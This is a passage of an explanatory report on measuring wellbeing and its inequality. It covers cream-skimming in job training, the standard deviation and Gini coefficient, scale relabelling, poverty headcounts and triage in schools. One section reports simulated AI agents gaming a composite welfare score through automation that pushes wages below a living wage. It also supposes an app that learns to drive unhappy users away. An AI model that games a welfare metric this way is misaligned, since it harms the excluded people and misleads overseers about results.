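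### Job training for people who are easy to place

Job-training programmes can control who is counted in their results by choosing whom they admit. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local American centres received money according to how many trainees found work and what they earned. A centre could therefore get more money by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway, a practice called cream-skimming. Suppose one centre admits 100 people, of whom 80 would have found work without it, and 82 do. Another admits 100 people, of whom 30 would have found work without it, and 50 do. The first centre has the higher placement rate, although the second has helped ten times as many people into work.

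Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, estimated the size of this effect in Tennessee, where programmes placed 71% of participants in jobs. The rate would have been about 62% if the programmes had picked participants at random from everyone eligible. The people missing from the programmes were mainly those with little education or poor health.

However, using records on everyone who applied to a training centre over two years, *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996) found that case workers there preferred the least employable applicants. Financial incentives may have worked against that preference. The two findings are compatible because the Tennessee comparison includes eligible people who never applied, and the people with the greatest difficulties may be among them.

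The harm from cream-skimming may also have been limited. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that it made little difference to efficiency. A bigger problem was that the short-term results used to reward centres were only weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to the programme's long-term effects. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), a review of the evidence, concluded that rewards had encouraged cream-skimming and other strategic behaviour but had mostly failed to make training more effective.

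The case workers who favoured the hardest cases show that people's values can offset a bad incentive. An automated planner that only maximised its score would have no such values, though one built on a language model might have some, depending on its training.

### Wellbeing as a target for AI

The school and job-training cases are evidence of people changing who is counted, while the evidence on AI systems rewarded for wellbeing comes from simulations and proposals.

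One of the most direct proposals comes from Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*. They suggest giving AI systems the objective

*R* = *α*Π + *βF*

where Π is a conventional goal such as profit or engagement, *F* is a weighted total of how well people are flourishing, and *α* and *β* set the balance between them. Flourishing has six dimensions, including physical, financial and relational wellbeing. As AI makes goods more abundant, *F* would become the dominant part of the objective.

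Ruan and colleagues anticipate that a total can hide losses, so they would normally approve an AI project only if the total gain was positive, no important dimension fell below an agreed threshold and no substantially affected group suffered an unacceptable loss. The result would also have to hold up under different weights and measures, and the project would have to do at least as well as feasible alternatives. They say the framework needs field trials and is not ready to serve as an autonomous reward function.

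In the example town, the rule about group losses could block policy A, but only because the survey would show the minority losing a point. The rule would not protect the 40 people outside the frame from policy C. The proposal also supplements surveys with faster indicators, such as sickness absence and use of support services. Ruan and colleagues warn that these can rise either because conditions get worse or because access improves. A system rewarded for low use of mental health services could succeed by making them harder to reach.

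*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) shows how a learning system can exploit a composite welfare score. The score multiplies measures of people's agency, their wellbeing and the stability of the economy. Agency depends partly on whether wages cover living costs, and wellbeing partly on free time. Kandasamy simulated industry, government and the population as separate agents. In the version based on the United States, agents that followed a formula for the intended optimum scored about 1.05 to 1.15. Agents that learned by trial and error reached 1.4 to 1.7 through much more automation. People had more free time, but their wages fell below the living-wage floor.

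Multiplying the components was supposed to prevent this, because a collapse in one pulls down the score. But wellbeing more than doubled while agency fell by only about a third, so the score still rose. Kandasamy recommends enforcing a minimum level of redistribution separately, because this outcome and the intended one can't be told apart from the score alone. The simulation shows gains in one part of life making up for losses in another, but it does not test whether a system would sacrifice a small group.

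Other researchers have trained AI planners to set taxes for simulated populations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist, in which simulated workers adapt to taxes while a planner adjusts the rates to maximise social welfare. The planner found tax schedules that a standard economic analysis did not. However, how well these schedules rank depends on how welfare is defined and on whether workers respond in ways the model leaves out. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) judges a planner in the same environment by equality multiplied by productivity. The planner in *LLM Economist* (2025) is a language model. It achieved 84.9% of the best possible welfare when its instructions encouraged it both to explore new tax schedules and to settle on good ones.

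The simulation records how every worker is doing, and no government has data that complete. These planners therefore cannot gain by neglecting people outside the data or by moving people out of it, so their success is weak evidence of how a planner would behave with an incomplete survey.

It is still conjecture that an AI system would raise a real population's wellbeing score in these ways. To clear an estate, it would need power over housing, or officials who followed its advice. An app that tries to maximise the average wellbeing of its current users would need much less power. If 900 users score 7 and 100 score 4, the average is 6.70. If half of those who score 4 leave, the average rises to 6.84, and the system may learn to repeat whatever drove them away. The developer could remove this reward by continuing to survey everyone who used the app at the start, including those who left.

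## Measuring inequality of wellbeing

One possible safeguard against a misleading average is to publish a measure of inequality next to it. The usual choice is the standard deviation:

standard deviation = √(average of (score − mean)²)

It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer. If a population consists of two groups, and everyone in a group has the same score, the formula reduces to

standard deviation = gap between the groups × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

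where *p* is the share of people in either group. In the example town, the minority make up 6.25% of the people on the sampling frame. With perfect weighting, the published standard deviation is 0.36 now, 0.65 under policy A and 0.12 under policy B. Policy A has the highest published mean, but the jump in the standard deviation would warn readers that some people might be losing out.

### The standard deviation and the Gini coefficient

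Economists usually measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Kalmijn and Veenhoven (2005), in *Measuring Inequality of Happiness in Nations*, asked whether happiness researchers should use the Gini coefficient too. They constructed sets of happiness scores, ranked the sets from least to most unequal, and checked which of nine statistics gave the same ranking.

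The Gini coefficient failed because of what it divides by. In a large sample, it equals

Gini = average gap between two randomly chosen people / (2 × mean)

The Gini coefficient divides the differences between people's scores by the mean. This works for money, which has a natural zero, but the zero on a happiness scale is arbitrary. Suppose half the people in one country score 5 and half score 6, while in another country half score 1 and half score 2. The standard deviation is 0.5 in both countries, but the Gini coefficient is 0.05 in the first and 0.17 in the second, because the second has a lower mean.

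Kalmijn and Veenhoven also object that the Gini coefficient treats happiness as a total that people divide among themselves. They think happiness is more like temperature than income. Two people can pool their incomes, but mixing water at 40°C with water at 30°C does not produce water at 70°C.

Four statistics passed Kalmijn and Veenhoven's tests: the standard deviation, the average distance from the mean, the average gap between pairs of people, and the distance between the top and bottom quarters of the distribution. The first three ranked eight eastern European countries in the same order. They therefore saw no reason to give up the standard deviation, which researchers had already calculated for thousands of surveys.

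But their tests included a value judgement. They wanted a measure of inequality that was independent of how happy people were overall, so they required it to stay the same if the scores were flipped. Under this rule, a country where 80% of people are unhappy and 20% are happy is as unequal as one where the percentages are reversed.

The standard deviation treats scores above and below the mean alike, so it doesn't show on its own whether a population has a miserable minority. *The Relationship Between Subjective Wellbeing and Subjective Wellbeing Inequality* (Grimes, Jenkins and Tranquilli, 2022) gives an example from one round of the World Values Survey. Life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 2.3 in both the Philippines and Ukraine, and the most common answer in both was 5, but the Philippines had a long tail of dissatisfied people and Ukraine had a long tail of satisfied ones.

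### The limits of the scale

Scores from 0 to 10 leave less room for inequality when the mean is close to either end. For a mean *m*, the largest possible standard deviation is

√((10 − *m*)*m*)

On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean limits how large the standard deviation can be. A population reaches this limit when everyone answers either 0 or 10. The limit is 5.0 at a mean of 5, about 4.3 at a mean of 7.5, and 3.0 at a mean of 9. If a country becomes much more satisfied, its standard deviation may fall partly because people who would have answered above 10 cannot.

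Delhey and Kohler proposed dividing the standard deviation by its largest possible value at the same mean, which expresses inequality as a share of the maximum possible. Kalmijn and Veenhoven considered the problem minor in practice, because that maximum stays between 4 and 5 for any mean from 2 to 8, and national standard deviations were only about 1.3 to 2.5.

The correction can still change a conclusion. In O'Sullivan's figures, the standard deviation rose from 1.73 to 1.80 during the pandemic, when more British people gave low scores. But the mean fell, which raised the limit from 4.20 to 4.39, so the corrected figure stayed at 0.41. An office that published only the corrected figure would have reported no change in inequality.

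The corrected figure shows whether scores are as spread out as the scale allows for their mean. A minister deciding whether to help the least satisfied people would learn more from the uncorrected figure, and still more from the scores themselves.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Like the WELLBY, both versions of the standard deviation assume that every step on the scale is the same size. But life satisfaction is measured on an ordinal scale, so the numbers show only the order of the answers. Suppose half the people in one town answer 2 and half answer 4, while in another town half answer 7 and half answer 10. The standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.5, so the second town looks more unequal. If steps above 5 are half as large as steps below it, the second town's figure falls to 0.75, which makes it the more equal of the two.

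Comparisons of average happiness also depend on the choice of scale. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that surveys with a few answer categories can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They contrast happiness with height, which everyone agrees to measure in centimetres, because nobody knows whether the right unit for happiness is more like a centimetre or the logarithm of one.

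In one of their examples, two groups answer as follows:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group Y looks happier, whatever numbers a researcher gives the three answers. But each answer covers a range of feelings, so Bond and Lang fit a smooth curve to each group. Group Y has the higher estimated mean, 0.61 compared with 0.50, but its curve is also wider, which implies that more of group Y are extremely unhappy, even though slightly fewer chose the lowest answer. If extreme unhappiness is bad enough, group X has the higher mean.

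Bond and Lang prove that stretching part of the happiness scale can always reverse which of two groups has the higher mean, provided that happiness has no upper or lower limit and the groups' curves have the same shape but different widths. The two curves then cross somewhere, and stretching the scale on one side of the crossing reverses the means. The theorem does not cover measures of inequality. Bond and Lang say that different assumptions can easily change which group has the larger variance, but they do not claim that a simple reversal always exists.

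In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine well-known results, including those on marriage, disability and ageing. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

### How much relabelling is plausible?

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that many results cannot be reversed by giving the answers new numbers. Let *F*ₖ be the share of people who answer *k* or less, and *g*ₖ the size of the step from *k* to *k* + 1. Then

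change in the mean = −(*g*₀ × change in *F*₀ + *g*₁ × change in *F*₁ + … + *g*₉ × change in *F*₉)

If none of the shares rises and at least one falls, the mean goes up for any positive step sizes. A reversal requires some shares to rise and others to fall.

Policy B passes this test in the example town because nobody's score falls, so it is an improvement under any labelling of the scale. Policy A fails because it raises the share of people scoring 5 or less, even though most people's scores rise.

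Bond and Lang can reverse more results because they also allow for differences among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals speculative, since the survey contains no information about those differences. In German data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables they examined.

Kaiser's later work is less reassuring. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then show how they had understood the scale. Participants moved sliders, which started in random positions, until the distances between them matched the steps they had in mind.

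Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each person's scale from 0, if all the steps were equal, to 1, if one step covered the whole scale. The average was about 0.17 after they excluded careless answers and corrected for people who had not moved the sliders far enough. So most people used roughly, but not perfectly, equal steps.

They then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained over 28,000 estimates. With plausible unevenness in the scale, about 25% of the results could change sign. If the scale showed only the order of responses, about 60% could. Precise estimates were much less likely to change sign, but comparisons between effects, such as how much income would make up for unemployment, varied a lot even under plausible relabelling, which is a problem for appraisals that use the WELLBY.

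The choice between policies A and B is also easily reversed. B's mean is 0.02 higher on a full count, but A's is higher if each step above 7 is worth 12% more than each step below it. Such a scale scores only about 0.02 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, far less than the average person's 0.17.

The concern raised by the standard deviation is much more robust. Among people in the sampling frame, the scores are 5.0 and 7.7 under policy A, and 7.0 and 7.5 under policy B. The range under B lies entirely within the range under A, so A is more unequal however much wellbeing each step on the scale represents.

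Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) recommends. Relabelling cannot change which group has the higher median, because the person in the middle stays in the middle. But in the example town that person belongs to the majority, so a council that maximised the median would choose policy A, with a median of 7.7, over policy B, with a median of 7.5.

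### Measures that use only the order

Allison and Foster also started from the median. For two populations with the same median, they call the first less spread out if its share of people at or below each score is no larger than the second's for scores under the median, and no smaller for scores from the median upwards. The first population is then at least as close to the median on both sides. This comparison does not depend on the size of the steps between scores.

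It often gives no answer, however. Policy A raises the majority and therefore the median, so the rule cannot compare the town before and after. Allison and Foster's index always gives a number:

AF = mean score of people at or above the median − mean score of people below it

If five people score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6 and another five score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the index is the difference between the two groups' means, 8.2 − 4.8 = 3.4. But an index based on means again depends on the numbers used to label the answers, so Allison and Foster advise checking it with different numbers.

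Cowell and Flachaire removed the labels altogether by replacing each person's score with their status, or position in the distribution. Looking down, a person's status *s* is the share of people with the same score or a lower one. Looking up, it is the share with the same score or a higher one. When everyone gives the same answer, everyone has the maximum status of 1. The index measures how far people fall short of that:

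*I*₀ = −average of ln(*s*)

*I*_α = (average of *s*^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)), for α between 0 and 1

Suppose 25% of people are in the bottom category and 75% are in the top one. Looking down, people at the bottom have a status of 0.25 and people at the top have a status of 1. Looking up, people at the bottom have a status of 1 and people at the top have a status of 0.75. With α = 0, the two indices are

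- looking down: −0.25 × ln(0.25) = 0.35
- looking up: −0.75 × ln(0.75) = 0.22

Swapping the shares also swaps the results, so the difference between the two indices, unlike the standard deviation, shows which way a distribution is skewed. When the downward index is larger, as it is here, the distribution has a tail of people at the bottom.

Two descriptions of α seem to conflict, but both are correct. Grimes and colleagues call it sensitivity to inequality, because a higher α gives a higher index for the same population. *Inequality in Education* (2021), which uses the downward index to compare Indigenous and other Australians, explains that a *smaller* α puts more weight on people with low status. With α = 0, a status of 0.1 adds 3.3 times as much to the index as a status of 0.5, but with α = 0.9 it adds only 1.9 times as much.

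An index that does not use the size of the steps cannot measure how far people fall. In the example town, the minority stay below the majority and above the 40 people outside the frame under policies A, B and C. On a full count, the downward index with α = 0 is 0.27 now and under all three policies, so it cannot be used to distinguish a policy that harms the minority from one that helps them.

The index can even improve when some people become less satisfied. If the minority's satisfaction fell from 6.0 to 4.0, it would match that of the people at the bottom, leaving two levels of satisfaction instead of three. The downward index would drop from 0.27 to 0.23.

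Something similar happens in real data. In one round of the World Values Survey, Grimes and colleagues found that the United Kingdom and Venezuela had the same upward index (0.67) and the same downward index (0.78), but standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.0 respectively.

### Are people less satisfied in unequal countries?

Inequality of wellbeing might matter partly because it makes people in general less satisfied. Goff, Helliwell and Mayraz (2016), in *Inequality of Subjective Well-Being as a Comprehensive Measure of Inequality*, tested this with four large surveys, three of them international and one comparing American states. They argue that the standard deviation of life satisfaction is a broader measure than the Gini coefficient of income because it captures inequality in everything people care about, including health, rights and friendships as well as money.

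They compared people of similar age, sex, education and marital status, and adjusted for average income in their country or state. Each figure below shows how many standard deviations a person's life satisfaction differs, on average, when inequality is one standard deviation higher:

| Survey | Inequality of life satisfaction | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey | −0.21 | −0.07 |
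| World Values Survey | −0.17 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Gallup World Poll | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Gallup-Healthways, US states | −0.05 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Across the surveys as a whole, a one-point fall in the standard deviation was associated with about the same gain in satisfaction as a tripling of national income per person.

The limits of the scale could by themselves produce a link between more unequal life satisfaction and a lower average, since countries with high average satisfaction have less room for spread. Goff and colleagues give reasons to think these limits explain only part of the link. It was stronger among people who wanted smaller income differences, even though the scale has the same limits for everyone. Inequality of life satisfaction was also associated with lower trust in other people, and adjusting for mean satisfaction hardly changed that association.

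Finally, they estimated how people might have answered on a scale without limits, using assumptions that should exaggerate the problem. They conclude that the scale explains at most a third of the link, but their World Values Survey result suggests a little more, since the figure shrinks from −0.17 to −0.10, or by about 40%.

Grimes and colleagues reanalysed World Values Survey answers from 302,919 people and first obtained a result close to the original, −0.15. The link disappeared when they compared each country only with itself over time and adjusted for worldwide trends. That suggests the original result reflected lasting differences between countries, such as culture or institutions, rather than inequality itself. However, Goff and colleagues still found a link within countries in the Gallup World Poll, though it was half as strong.

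The answer also depended on the measure. With a model suited to ordinal answers, Grimes and colleagues obtained these results:

| Measure of inequality | Link with life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | None |
| Standard deviation with Delhey and Kohler's correction | Positive |
| Allison and Foster's index | None |
| Cowell and Flachaire, looking up (α = 0) | Negative |
| Cowell and Flachaire, looking down (α = 0) | Positive |

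To interpret the last two rows, Grimes and colleagues split the Cowell and Flachaire indices into an average, which represents inequality, and a difference, which represents skewness (the direction in which the distribution leans). Skewness was strongly related to satisfaction, but inequality was not. People were more satisfied where many others had high scores and less satisfied where many had low ones. Grimes and colleagues suggest that misery may affect other people through sympathy or crime, while success may give them hope.

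The study also raises a more mundane explanation, which is that a country where many people have high scores has, by definition, many satisfied people. On a scale with only two answers, the downward index exceeds the upward one exactly when most people choose the higher answer, so "skewness" is just another measure of the level of satisfaction. With ten or eleven answers, the connection is weaker but remains. The study is therefore weak evidence that one person's misery lowers another's satisfaction, though it does show that a claim about inequality can depend entirely on the chosen index.

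### Inequality-Adjusted Happiness

An office could also combine the mean and the standard deviation in one figure. Veenhoven and Kalmijn (2005), in *Inequality-Adjusted Happiness in Nations*, proposed an index from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to raising happiness and reducing inequality. For scores from 0 to 10, it is

IAH = 9.6 × (mean − 0.414 × standard deviation) + 3.96

"Inequality-Adjusted Happiness in Nations" (Veenhoven and Kalmijn, 2005) presents an index that combines a country's average happiness with how widely happiness varies among its people, giving the two equal weight on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 90 countries in the 1990s, Malta scored highest with 74 and Tanzania lowest with 20. Richer countries tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68.

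Veenhoven and Kalmijn admit that giving the mean and the standard deviation equal weight in their index is arbitrary, though no more so than any other choice. The weights are equal in the index's geometry, but the mean has more influence in practice. A one-point rise in the standard deviation cancels out a rise of only 0.41 points in the mean, and standard deviations vary little. On the British figures for the pandemic, the index falls from 71 to 68, and the lower mean accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall.

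Another approach is to ask people how much inequality they would accept. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* estimates this from people's choices, then calculates the score that would be as good as the actual spread of UK scores if everyone had it. The mean was 7.45. The equivalent score was 6.53 using average attitudes to inequality in society, and 5.69 using the median attitude. This 0.84-point difference comes only from the choice of how to summarise people's attitudes.

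### Would these measures protect the minority?

The example town shows what each measure would tell the council:

| | Published mean | Published standard deviation | Published IAH | Standard deviation on a full count | IAH on a full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.41 | 0.36 | 73.6 | 0.76 | 70.7 |
| Policy A | 7.53 | 0.65 | 73.7 | 1.09 | 70.2 |
| Policy B | 7.47 | 0.12 | 75.2 | 0.50 | 72.7 |
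| Policy C | 7.47 | 0.12 | 75.2 | 0.88 | 70.4 |

The published standard deviation shows policy A's effect on inequality but not C's. Under C, it falls from 0.36 to 0.12, while inequality in the whole town rises from 0.76 to 0.88. A council that saw only the survey would announce that C had made people more satisfied and more equal.

Unlike the published mean, the combined index ranks B above A. It still rates A very slightly above doing nothing when calculated from survey data. With a full count, it rates both A and C below doing nothing, although both raise the true mean. In this example, using an inequality measure together with better coverage therefore protects people in a way that neither would alone.

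In a real town, where people within each group differ, the standard deviation would give much less warning about policy A. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1.7, the published standard deviation would rise only from 1.74 to 1.82. With a survey of 500 people, the margin of error would be about 0.11, so the council could easily mistake the rise for chance. Small groups have little influence on either the standard deviation or the mean.

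Rewarding an agency for lower inequality can also give it more reason to lose track of people. If the council moves the minority into hostels outside the frame, as in the previous section, and their score falls to 4.0, the published standard deviation drops to 0 and the combined index rises to 76. With everyone counted, the standard deviation rises from 0.76 to 1.05.

The standard deviation also improves when people who are doing well become worse off. If the majority fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and nobody gained, the standard deviation would drop from 0.36 to 0.24. Philosophers disagree about whether such a change is better in any respect. The combined index would fall in this case, because the loss in the mean outweighs the gain in equality.

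A small drop in one person's score raises the index if that score is more than about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. This cannot happen in the UK, where the cutoff would be above the maximum score of 10. But in a country with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the cutoff is 8.8, and the index would rise if someone's score fell from 10 to 9.

A rise in inequality can be harmless too. If 60 members of the majority went from 7.5 to 9.5 under policy B, the published standard deviation would increase from 0.12 to 0.51 even though nobody's score fell. A rule against any policy that raises the standard deviation would block this one. When the standard deviation rises, the council would do better to find out whose scores changed and in which direction.

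## Thresholds, headcounts and help for people near the cutoff

A count of people with low scores avoids two weaknesses of the standard deviation. The count does not rise when people who are already doing well do better, and it does not depend on how much wellbeing each step on the scale represents.

A headcount can also reveal changes that barely affect the mean, as the yearly figures in Cotofan's *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) show. Between 2012 and 2023, mean life satisfaction in the UK barely changed, from 7.42 to 7.45. But the share of people answering 5 or less fell from 16% to 13%, and the share answering 9 or 10 fell from 26% to 24%. Some of this may be due to the switch from home visits to telephone interviews in 2020.

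### Where to draw the line

ONS counts scores from 0 to 4 as low, which covers about 5% of adults. The World Wellbeing Movement, which campaigns for governments to put wellbeing first, includes scores of 5 in what it calls the Happiness Poverty Line, and about one in eight adults score 5 or less. Both figures come from the APS, so the difference is entirely due to people who answer 5.

*The UK Wellbeing Report* (Cotofan, 2024) lists how many people chose each answer over about a decade. Before weighting, 5.2% of the 1.39 million answers were from 0 to 4, and 7.6% were 5.

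ONS gives several reasons for its line. When it tested the questions, people treated 5 as an important dividing point and saw lower numbers as largely negative. In its initial analysis, ONS found that people who score 4 or less are much more likely to be in circumstances associated with poor wellbeing than people who score even one point higher. ONS also wants the group to be narrow enough to give clear insight into the lives of the worst off.

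In Cotofan's counts for life satisfaction, 15% of people answer 5 or 6, 51% answer 7 or 8, and 29% answer 9 or 10. These figures contradict another of ONS's reasons, which is that the three percentages are similar.

The UK government's *Wellbeing*, a short paper on the survey's first results from 2011, also proposed counting scores of 0 to 4 as low. Unemployment, bad health, renting and smoking were most common among people in this band, less common among those who scored 5 or 6, and least common among those with higher scores. The paper suggests that this makes the bands distinct groups, but a steady gradient would produce the same pattern wherever the government drew the lines.

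The argument for a cutoff of 5 or less is based on the size of the group. Cotofan wanted a group larger than the ONS one and similar in size to the population in income poverty, and limited the definition to the UK. In 2021 to 2022, 13% of people were in absolute income poverty before housing costs and 17% after them. About 20% of the life satisfaction answers were 6 or less, so the figure after housing costs fits a cutoff of 6 slightly better than a cutoff of 5. A similar headcount does not show that people who answer 5 are doing badly, or that they are the same people who are short of money.

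Some people who answered 5 may be choosing the middle of the scale. More people answered 5 than 6, and 3.6 times as many answered 5 as 4. The ONS threshold is better supported because it draws on what people mean by their answers and on how they live.

Moving the cutoff also changes comparisons between groups. In the 2011 data, 10% of unemployed people and 2% of employed people scored below 4, a ratio of five to one. The shares scoring below 7 were 44% and 20%, so the ratio fell to about two to one, but the gap grew from 8 to 24 percentage points. Atkinson (1987) argues in *On the Measurement of Poverty* that people measuring poverty make different judgments and need to recognise them explicitly.

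In the example town, each line misses a change that the other picks up:

| Full count | 4 or less | 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4% | 4% |
| Policy A | 4% | 10% |
| Policy B | 0% | 4% |
| Policy C | 4% | 4% |

Under policy A, 100 people lose a point each, but the policy appears to do no harm when the ONS line is used. It looks much worse with the World Wellbeing Movement's line, but policy B then no longer appears to help anyone. Under policy C, 40 people fall from 4.0 to 3.0, which doesn't change the headcount with either line.

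### How far below the line people are

The economist Amartya Sen criticised poverty headcounts for ignoring how far below the line people are. A headcount can even fall if someone takes money from the poorest person and gives it to a person just below the line, who then crosses it. Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, proposed a new measure to avoid such shortcomings:

*S* = *H*(*I* + (1 − *I*)*G*)

where *H* is the headcount, *I* is the average shortfall of poor people as a fraction of the poverty line, and *G* is the Gini coefficient of income among them.

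In 1984, the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke introduced a simpler family of measures. If *z* is the line, *y* is a person's income or score, and *N* is the size of the whole population, then

*P*_α = (1/*N*) × sum over people below the line of ((*z* − *y*)/*z*)^α

With α = 0, everyone below the line counts as 1, so the result is the headcount. With α = 1, people count in proportion to their shortfall, which gives the poverty gap. With α = 2, they count in proportion to the square of their shortfall, so someone 4 points below the line counts 16 times as much as someone 1 point below it.

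Cotofan's counts show how much this matters for British life satisfaction. With the line at 5, so that scores from 0 to 4 fall below it, people with each score contribute the following shares of the total:

| Score | Headcount (α = 0) | Gap (α = 1) | Squared gap (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 29% | 46% |
| 1 | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 17% | 6% |

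People who answer 4 are the largest group in the headcount but add very little to the squared gap. A government trying to reduce the headcount would therefore look for ways to move people from 4 to 5, while one trying to reduce the squared gap would start with people who answer 0.

### Three people and three points

Suppose three people score 4, 3 and 1, the line is 5, and a council can raise their scores by 3 points in total:

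| What the council does | Final scores | People below 5 | Total gap | Total squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Lifts two people to the line | 5, 5, 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Lifts one to the line and helps the lowest | 5, 3, 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gives all 3 points to the lowest | 4, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gives 2.5 to the lowest and 0.5 to the middle person | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |

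To minimise the headcount, the council lifts the first two people and leaves the third at 1. To minimise the squared gap, it gives most of the points to the person at 1. Once that person reaches 3, the two lowest scores are equal, so the council splits the last point between those two people. The total gap is 4 however the council distributes the points, so minimising it gives no reason to choose one distribution over another.

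### Spending an anti-poverty budget

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved this in general. They assumed that a government has a fixed budget, knows everyone's income, can give any amount to any poor person, and takes nothing from the poor. The best way to spend the budget depends on the measure:

| Measure | Best use of the budget |
|---|---|
| Headcount, or α below 1 | Lift the least poor to the line, starting with those closest to it |
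| α = 1 | Give it to any poor people, as long as nobody ends up above the line |
| α above 1 | Raise the poorest together to a common level |
| Sen's index | Help the least poor, the poorest or both, depending on incomes and the budget |

In one of their examples, ten people are below a poverty line of $20. One has 10 cents, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. If the government has $10.10 to spend, it can minimize Sen's poverty index by giving 10 cents to the person with $19.90 and the other $10 to the poorest people, with nearly all of that going to the person who has 10 cents.

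A government that aims only to reduce the headcount can even be left with money it has no reason to spend. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example with four poor people, whose incomes are $80, $100, $800 and $1,000, a poverty line of $1,100 and a budget of $1,000. The government spends $400 to lift the two richest of them to the line. The remaining $600 is not enough to lift either of the others, so spending it would not reduce the headcount further.

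Crossing a line sometimes matters in itself. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures*, recall Adam Smith's remark that a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone a penny short of the price cannot buy the shirt and suffers the full shame. Fields and Bourguignon therefore add a fixed loss for being below the poverty line to a loss that grows with the shortfall.

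In the three-person example, suppose each person below 5 adds a fixed loss *D* to the total squared gap. If *D* is less than 2.5, the best final scores are still 4, 3.5 and 3.5. If *D* is between 2.5 and 8, the council should lift one person to 5 and raise the lowest to 3. If *D* is above 8, it should lift two people to 5 and leave the third at 1.

Fields and Bourguignon also show that when some people are just below the line, a small enough budget should go entirely to them, however small the fixed loss. The measure can therefore justify neglecting the poorest when the budget is very small. Life satisfaction has no obvious equivalent of the shirt, since answering 5 instead of 4 doesn't make anything new available to a person. The best argument for a fixed loss would be a sharp change in people's circumstances between those two answers. ONS reports such a change, but only from an initial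 analysis.

The theorems are about money, which is easier to transfer than satisfaction. In the three-person example, the first small gain for the person at 1 reduces the squared gap twice as much as the same gain for the person at 3. If helping the person at 1 costs more than twice as much, a council minimising the squared gap would start with the person at 3.

### Triage in schools

When a state judges a school by its pass rate, the school has a reason to concentrate on pupils just short of passing. *Below the bubble* (Booher-Jennings, 2005) described this practice, known as educational triage, at an urban elementary school in Texas. Teachers gave extra help to "bubble kids", the pupils on the threshold of passing, and referred some weaker pupils for special education so that their scores would not harm the school's rating.

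In a later article, Booher-Jennings quotes a consultant who advised teachers to mark in yellow the pupils who could pass with a little extra help and in red those who had no chance. The teachers were then to focus on the yellow group, who would bring "the biggest return on your investment".

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for triage beyond a single school, using test scores from Chicago's public schools. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, after No Child Left Behind had raised the stakes, with fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores but took the test the year before. Pupils in the middle of the range scored roughly a tenth of a standard deviation higher than expected, but the weakest pupils did no better than expected. The same pattern appeared after the school district introduced a similar reform in 1996.

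The weakest pupils had further to catch up, so they might have gained little even with equal attention. But the pass standard was harder for some grades and years than for others, and the gains varied with the standard in a way that suggests teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whatever standard applied.

Other studies did not find neglect of this kind. In *Accountability Incentives*, published in Education Next, Matthew Springer noted that press reports of triage relied almost entirely on anecdotes. Springer found that pupils below the standard in failing schools made larger gains than expected, and not at the expense of high achievers. Helen Ladd and Douglas Lauen (2010) followed pupils in North Carolina over ten years and found little or no evidence that schools ignored those far below the standard. North Carolina also judged schools by how much their pupils improved, which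 may have weakened the incentive to concentrate on pupils near the cutoff.

Pass rates can therefore lead to triage, but do not always. The risk for wellbeing statistics depends on whether an agency can identify people near the cutoff. Teachers can do this because they know their pupils' practice scores. A council does not know who answered 4 in a national survey, but a clinic or housing service that asks its own clients about life satisfaction would know.

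Helping only the people nearest the cutoff would reduce the headcount more under the World Wellbeing Movement's line than under the ONS line. Raising everyone who answers 4 by one point would cut the ONS headcount from 5.2% to 3.1%. Raising everyone who answers 5 by one point would cut the World Wellbeing Movement's headcount from 12.8% to 5.2%, without helping anyone who scores 4 or less.

### Reporting several lines

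A statistics office could publish the share of people at or below every score without extra interviews. If an agency moved people from 4 to 5 and helped no one else, readers would see that the share at 4 or below had fallen but the share at 3 or below had not. Readers could also use these shares to apply Kaiser and Vendrik's test of whether relabelling the scale could reverse a change in the mean.

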